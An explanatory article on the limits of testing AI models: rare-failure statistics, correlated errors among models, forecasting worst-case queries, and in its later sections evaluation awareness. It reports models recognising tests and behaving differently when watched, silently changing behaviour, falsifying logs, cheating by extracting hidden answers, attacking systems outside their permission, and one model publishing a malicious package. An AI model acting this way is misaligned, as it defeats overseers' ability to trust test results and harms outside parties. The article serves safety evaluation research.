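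In one case, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its centre was. ChatGPT described a different earthquake and repeatedly rejected the user's corrections, relying on out-of-date sources. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. None of the judges had a list of these particular failures to look for.

A doubled likelihood of a breach is a weak signal by itself. Suppose the mood worsens in 100 of 1,000 conversations, and 2 per cent of those contain a breach, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. Searching only those 100 covers two breaches and misses nine. This saves the judges effort because breaches are more common there, but it can't measure how many failures there are overall.

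The signal is also weakest when the user likes a bad answer. GPT-4o's flattery pleased many people, and Moffatt had no reason to be annoyed when Air Canada's chatbot gave him the wrong refund rule. Sheahan reports that judges sometimes found problems users seemed not to have noticed, but something in the conversation still had to draw the judges' attention. They found one possible romance scam partly by luck, because the messages the user wanted help with were full of distress.

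Users may also be upset by bad news or a correct refusal, so the judges have to work out what went wrong instead of just counting complaints. On a test set with severity ratings from human experts, GPT-5 found more of the real problems than the older models o3 and o1, raised fewer false alarms for each real problem it found, and rated severity more accurately. The test set came from OpenAI's traffic and red-teaming and contained an unusually large share of problems, so the judges' accuracy could differ in ordinary use.

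### Three kinds of test on the same applications

A pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave red-teamers and ordinary users the same products and compared what happened, which none of OpenAI's studies did. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications, which the pilot tested in up to three ways. Under NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing checks claimed abilities with fixed prompts, red-teaming puts the application under stress, and field testing examines regular use.

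The applications performed harmless tasks that stood in for riskier ones. One kind discussed television series without giving away the plot, in place of protecting private information. Another planned meals around a user's diet, and a third gave travel advice. Red-teamers tried to make the travel application state falsehoods with confidence, such as by describing a drive from San Diego to Honolulu, while field testers used it to plan their own trips. Withholding information that the application was allowed to give also counted as a failure, so an application couldn't do well by refusing everything.

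NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher scores mean more risk. Each column shows a different application and task, so scores can't be compared across columns.

| Kind of test | Travel advice | Television | Meal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

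Each application got its worst score from a different kind of test. A team that had used only red-teaming would have seen less risk in the television application than field testing suggested, and less in the meal planner than a few fixed prompts suggested.

The scoring may partly explain these differences. The red-teaming and field-testing scores average the judgements of trained annotators with the testers' answers to a questionnaire, and the two groups answered different questions. Red-teaming scores are slightly higher than field-testing scores for all three applications if only the annotators' judgements count. The field testers' poor opinion of the television application reversed that order in its combined scores. The meal planner's high score in model testing came from only eight listed prompts, so a few bad answers could have had a large effect.

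The scores combine several judgements about quality and risk, and they don't estimate how often an application fails. Even for these simple tasks, the annotators sometimes had trouble deciding what counted as a failure. Of 741 uncalibrated judgements about whether an application had broken its rules, 111 were "unable to determine".

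## Failures too rare to appear in tests

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in deployment simulation. If a developer tests a random sample of 1 million conversations, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ with *p* = 10⁻⁷ and *n* = 10⁶, or about 9.5 per cent. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily.

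### The rule of three

A run of tests without a failure does put a limit on how often a model fails. If the true failure probability is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence rules out any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5 per cent. The largest value left is the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

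*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

These figures are limits rather than estimates, so a model that passes 1,000 tests may be far better than the first row suggests. A short test can't show which of two good models is better. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes the similar point that models with comparable benchmark scores can differ by orders of magnitude in their expected number of failures in use.

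If one of the *n* tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so a developer would need about 47 million tests instead of 30 million to show a failure rate below one in 10 million.

A large company could generate 30 million replies, about 23 times the number of conversations in OpenAI's study of deployment simulation, but judging them is harder than generating them. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000, people have to check 3,000 false alarms. Passing every test is also very little evidence that a failure is absent if the judge can't detect that failure.

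### Why testing can't certify extremely low rates

Aircraft designers faced this problem long before language models. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems that could fail.

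*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

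Testing can take impractically long even if engineers try to save time by fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs from an earlier experiment, assuming that each program would keep improving at the same pace until it was reliable enough. Finding the last fault alone would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

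Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a long run without failures. If the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees the program run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000, and a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion. An observer must watch it run for a billion hours without failure before it has an even chance of lasting a billion more. Someone who already had good reasons to trust the program can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the test.

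Most uses of a language model don't need anything like this reliability. The argument matters for the few failures that a developer could hardly tolerate even once, such as an agent disabling a hospital's systems. A developer can test a chatbot faster than a flight computer by running thousands of conversations at the same time. Butler and Finelli concede that fast testing can make certification possible for slow systems. For example, if a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing would take only about 16 days. Fast testing helps less with agents, because thirty million tasks of three hours each would take about 10,000 years of total running time, even if spread over many machines.

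### What engineers add to testing

Very reliable software does exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for that reliability came from many copies in long use, which engineers don't have before release. They have to base their confidence on other grounds, which apply only partly to learned models.

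One way to guard against failures too rare to appear in tests is to keep the design simple and change it in small steps. Another, common outside software, is to test under exaggerated stress. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will also hold 50, so an engineer can overload it once and learn about every lighter load. Software failures usually depend on particular combinations of conditions, so passing a hard test doesn't guarantee success on an easier one. A language model may, for example, solve a difficult tax problem and then get a due date wrong.

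A good track record gives less assurance than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a development method's next product will succeed at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), if its previous *n* products all succeeded and nobody had any earlier reason to trust or distrust the method. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent. The formula also assumes that the new product is like the old ones, which is doubtful for a model with new abilities.

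A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, as the argument about the largest product that the calculator can store does. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof may contain a mistake, and that it applies to a formal description of the system rather than to the system in the real world. Proof-checking software has greatly reduced the first problem. The second is worse for a language model, because nobody has a formal description of a safe or tactful reply. But engineers can prove things about the ordinary code around the model. For example, they can prove that a twenty-line program blocks every refund above €200, whatever the model outputs.

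### Redundancy and shared mistakes

Engineers also use redundancy, which means running several versions of a component and taking a majority vote. A system with three versions gives a wrong result only if at least two are wrong at once. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. No test could establish such a low rate directly, but 3 million tests of each version would support the calculation if the failures were independent.

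Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately but from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be included. In a million further tests, 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed.

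However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127. On two tests, eight programs failed. Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used.

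Versions of a program can fail together even if their programmers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each of two versions fails on a random half of the hard inputs and none of the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 2,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one input in 4 million. But both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or one input in 4,000, which is 1,000 times as often.

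Engineers therefore have to measure joint failures directly, but these can also be too rare to appear in tests. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A team could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If the team then assumed that the versions fail independently, it would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

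AI has made extra versions of a program cheap to write. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 programs written by coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 48 programs that passed the entry tests, 27 never failed in a million further tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many contained the same mistake, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

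Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times; the other 47 averaged about 173 failures each. Knight and Leveson had likewise concluded only that redundancy may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, not that it is useless.

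Language models make similar mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two multiple-choice leaderboards. On one, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies. The models are now old, but the link between accuracy and similar errors gives little reason to expect newer models' errors to be more independent.

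A majority vote among AI models can pick a wrong answer when many of them make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one.

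Shared errors also weaken the common practice of using one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 replies and a second model misses one dangerous answer in 100. If their errors are independent, one reply in a million is dangerous and goes undetected. If shared misconceptions make the second model miss half of the dangerous answers, the rate rises to one in 20,000.

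It can be better to pair a model with a simple conventional check than with another model. Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* extends an approach by Littlewood and Rushby that avoids having to measure how two versions' failures depend on each other. The approach pairs a very reliable version with one so simple that it may have no faults at all. If the first fails on one input in 10,000, and engineers put the chance that the second has any fault at 1 per cent, the chance that both fail on an input is at most about one in a million, provided that the doubts about the two are unrelated. The program that blocks large refunds could be the second version, but it protects only against large refunds.

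### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that haven't appeared in any test. They use the fact that a query can have a small chance of causing a failure even if it doesn't cause one when tested. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 tries, a single test will almost certainly record a refusal, but the request is much more dangerous than one that never works.

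The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is the *f*(*x*) in the formula for failure probability, applied to one kind of failure. Researchers can estimate it by sending the same query hundreds of times. If they are looking for one exact sentence, they can instead calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities, which works even when the sentence is far too rare to turn up in repeated trials.

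The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, one in 1,000 becomes −1.93 and one half becomes 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high. In a set of 1,000 queries, the highest score represents about one query in 1,000 and the tenth highest about one in 100.
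4. Extend the line to estimate the score that only one query in 100,000 or one in 10 million would exceed.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. For a broad family of distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues assume the scores follow a distribution in this family.

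Let ψₙ be the score that one query in *n* exceeds, and let *a* and *b* be the slope and intercept of the line. Then

log(1 ÷ *n*) = *a* × ψₙ + *b*

The left side equals −log *n*, so

ψₙ = −(log *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*

The paper's last line has −(log *n* − *b*) ÷ *a*, which appears to be a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) restates the method with the plus sign. To turn a score ψ back into a probability, the researchers use *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

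In the invented example below, the line has a slope of −5.76 and an intercept of −19.57. The developer has tested 1,000 queries, so the first two rows come from the test and the rest are forecasts.

| One query in | Score exceeded | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.6 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.2 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 10,000 | −1.8 | 0.24% |
| 100,000 | −1.4 | 1.7% |
| 10 million | −0.6 | 16% |

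If the developer had sent each of the 1,000 queries once, the model would almost certainly have passed every test. But the worst of 10 million queries is forecast to succeed about one time in six. With the minus sign, the formula would give a score of 4.6 for one query in 1,000, whereas the developer had measured −2.2.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability, or "worst-query risk", among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They forecast this risk for four Claude models that are now several generations old.

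The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been very far off. The baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous kind of error, 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method. An unbiased method would underestimate the risk half the time, so the new method tends to overestimate it.

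These forecasts concerned one exact sentence per substance. In a smaller experiment, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key piece of the instructions. In some cases, no query in the test set worked more than half the time, but one in the larger set did. The method predicted 75 per cent of these cases.

A service can be risky even if each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the baseline.

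All of this assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. The experiments changed the number of queries, by at most a factor of 1,000, but not their kind. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it.

The forecast can fail even if nobody's behaviour changes, because a small sample may lack a rare kind of query. If one query in 5,000 is in Welsh, a test set of 1,000 has an 82 per cent chance of containing none. A billion queries would include about 200,000. If the model handles Welsh badly, the forecast, fitted only to other languages, will be much too low.

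Schwarzer and Niekum found errors in this direction with real prompts. They took conversations marked as toxic from the public WildChat collection and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose for its large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the set being forecast had only eight times as many prompts as the test set.

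One proposal is to train the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial tasks, this reduced the squared forecasting error by factors of 14 to 60. It also improved forecasts on the toxic prompts. It is unknown whether this would work for the rare failures of a leading commercial model.

### Searching for what a sample can't reach

To show that a failure occurs no more than once in 10 billion requests, a developer would need 30 billion successful tests. Forecasting from a sample won't help if the sample lacks the kind of request that causes the failure. The remaining option is to search for the failure with adversarial prompts. Testers can build on any wording that makes the failure more likely, so they don't have to wait for the right request to turn up.

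Jones and colleagues point out that a search for failures can find some that are too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others because it covers the wrong area or stops at a poor solution. It would also miss a planted trigger that only the holder of a secret key can activate.

Once a search has found a dangerous query, researchers can measure precisely how often it gets a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering a copy of the model to give harmful answers more often, then reweighting the results to recover the original model's rate. This gives a good estimate of that rate, *f*(*x*), but not of *Q*(*x*), the chance that somebody sends the query.

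A developer can sometimes set an upper bound on *Q*(*x*) by searching old conversations for similar requests. If a random sample of 300 million conversations contains none, the rule of three puts the share of such requests below one in 100 million. But the search has to recognise every rewording that would also work, and the result describes only past users. If someone posts the request on a popular forum, thousands of people may try it the next day.

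## Models that recognise a test

A payroll program calculates tax the same way for a real employee and for one a tester made up, because its code doesn't check which is which. It may still behave differently in a test, for example because the test server has more memory than the live one. But a conventional program recognises a test only if somebody has written code to do so.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the car's speed, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with this software. Researchers at West Virginia University had already noticed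 the difference between test and road emissions by measuring exhaust on the road.

A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI tracked this behaviour in the company's o3 model. During training that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment tests in which its reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

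### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from real use, for statements in its reasoning that it is being tested, and for resulting changes in its behaviour. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it or behaving differently.

Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and mistakes a share *s* of real conversations for tests. It misbehaves at a rate *a* when it thinks it is in a test and at a rate *b* otherwise. If tests and real conversations are alike in every other way, then

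rate in real use − rate in tests = (*r* − *s*) × (*b* − *a*)

If *r* is 99 per cent, *s* is 5 per cent, *a* is 1 per cent and *b* is 5 per cent, the model misbehaves in 1.04 per cent of tests but 4.8 per cent of real conversations. If *a* and *b* are equal, the two rates are the same, however good the model is at spotting tests. The difference between *r* and *s* limits how misleading a test result can be, but even a large difference doesn't show that the result is misleading. To find out whether it is, researchers also have to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes.

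### How well models recognise tests

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Williams and colleagues took three measurements of GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each finished transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Two monitors searched GPT-5.2's original reasoning. One looked for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and the other looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how its work would be graded, rewarded or monitored.

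| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy labels the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The reasoning contains metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The separate copy relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it misjudged real conversations, the users were mostly trying out the model or seeking help with school assignments. The answer also depends heavily on whether somebody asks the question, as shown by the gap between 100 per cent and 26.8 per cent or less.

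In simulated deployments, which replay the openings of real conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. This was a favourable case because GPT-5.2 was replying to its own past conversations rather than an older model's.

The traditional tests covered scheming, reward hacking, programming, mathematics and other question answering. None consisted of jailbreaks or harmful requests, so these results apply to adversarial prompts only by analogy.

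Some direct evidence suggests that the analogy may be poor. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. The table compares how often the original model mentioned a test with how often the trained model used the symbol.

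| Prompts | Original model's reasoning mentions an evaluation | Original model's reasoning mentions a test question | Trained model uses the symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.0% | 34.5% | 99.7% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 14.0% | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 7.5% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| StrongREJECT with a jailbreak added | 6.5% | 0.5% | 8.0% |
| SG-Bench with jailbreaks | 29.5% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
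| WildChat (real conversations) | 9.5% | 7.5% | 14.8% |

The trained model marked nearly every exam question with the symbol but treated most harmful requests much as it treated real conversations. One reason may be that real users also try jailbreaks, so a jailbreak isn't clear evidence of a test. The model was able to use the symbol with harmful requests, since it marked 94.3 per cent of its answers to HarmBench when the system prompt described the interaction as an evaluation.

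This is one fairly small model, and its training reinforced the symbol on test prompts where it already appeared, which may have made the model depend more on conspicuous cues. A leading commercial model might recognise a well-known list of jailbreaks at once, but a developer can't assume this just because models easily recognise a maths exam.

### What a model leaves unsaid

Developers usually track test awareness by searching a model's reasoning for statements about tests, but this can mislead them. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 detected 12.5 per cent of tests and Opus 4.6 detected 45.5 per cent. But the rate of unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent, so a developer who counted only those mentions would have concluded that the newer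 model was less aware.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for test awareness inside six open models and found in each an internal pattern that separated benchmark prompts from real conversations better than chance, scoring above 0.7 on the scale that Needham and colleagues used. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs contained no sign that it had recognised a test. The pattern's strength on a given prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The pattern may partly reflect differences in topic and style between benchmarks and real conversations, although the researchers derived it from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a test or real use.

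Reading a model's internal state cannot yet reliably replace reading what it writes. Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of methods on their trained model and checked the results against the symbol. None of the methods could reliably identify when the symbol would appear.

The same uncertainty affects what developers can conclude from safety training. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent has a strong incentive to falsify a log of readings that exceed a limit. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, metagaming in this test fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight.

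### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most direct experiments edit a model's reasoning and let it continue. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reports that removing thoughts about being in a test made covert misbehaviour more common, and inserting them made it less common. Anthropic got a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned tests much less often and, according to Hobbhahn, misbehaved more. Suppressing an internal pattern can have other effects, so editing the reasoning gives clearer evidence that thoughts about being tested affect behaviour.

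A model can also recognise a test and change its behaviour without saying so. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. They repeatedly resampled one model's reasoning until they detected no mention of a test, and it still used the hints 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a second, smaller model, the difference was 65.3 points. Because these models were deliberately trained to behave this way, the experiment shows that models can adapt to tests silently, but not that commercial models do.

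Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) report in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful prompts when an exchange seems to have no real consequences. Testing such a model with a list of jailbreaks would make it look less safe than it is.

OpenAI's agents also tend to do worse in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six had lower success rates in safety tests than in comparable real situations, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which did better in tests.

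Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the agents knew about the test. Telling them that it was an evaluation made no significant difference to their performance. Telling them the correct objective and telling them an incorrect one both changed performance substantially, in opposite directions. For example, suppose an agent has to finish a report but can't open one of the folders it needs. It may look for a way round the restriction if it thinks the test measures persistence, or stop and ask if it thinks the test measures respect for limits.

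Part of this effect is unsurprising, because the correct objective hints at what to do and an incorrect one misleads. But the gap between tests and real use was also largest in the models whose reasoning most often contained a wrong guess about the objective. This is only an association, but it fits the experiment and suggests that developers should check what objective a model infers for a test, as well as whether it recognises the test.

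Other models hardly change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing statements of awareness of being tested changed open reasoning models' answers only slightly, if at all. Similarly, when Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident, stronger evidence that the internet was real changed what the model wrote far more than how it acted.

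### Making tests harder to recognise

If models recognise tests by obvious cues, testers can remove some of those cues. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that models' awareness of being tested in simulated office scenarios depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the setting is. Removing system-prompt instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this awareness, even in capable models. Replaying real conversations removes more of these cues, because real users wrote the requests.

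Tests are harder to keep realistic as models improve and tasks require more tools. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of simulated coding tasks. The rate was 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76 per cent in the original real sessions, which came from several models. Rates of metagaming were almost identical in simulated and real use, so the simulation was closer to reality on this measure than on test awareness.

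Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in that simulation. To see whether awareness explained the improvement, OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer warnings. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the difference, but awareness that Astra didn't state still could.

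Another of Astra's good results is harder to interpret. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted a second copy of the secret in a nearby system they had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none. But Astra's reasoning contained much more metagaming here than in the coding simulation, largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible. OpenAI says developers can treat such tests much like tests a model has already seen in training. Apollo Research found stated awareness of being tested in 41.1 to 50.6 per cent of its own Astra samples, depending on the reasoning setting, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its brief evaluation were not substantial evidence either way.

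### Failures in tests that models recognise

A test can still reveal a failure when the model recognises it. In its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) reports a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR also saw the model reason extensively about the test environment, but it still cheated where METR could see.

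The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Astra when it simulated difficult security exercises in which the internet seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation.

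If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, these failures are much weaker evidence about real systems. But a model can wrongly conclude that its surroundings are simulated, as Mythos 5 did before it published a malicious package on the real internet.

Good results are harder to interpret when a model might recognise the test. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. It thinks a traditional evaluation before release could not check for this, since outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
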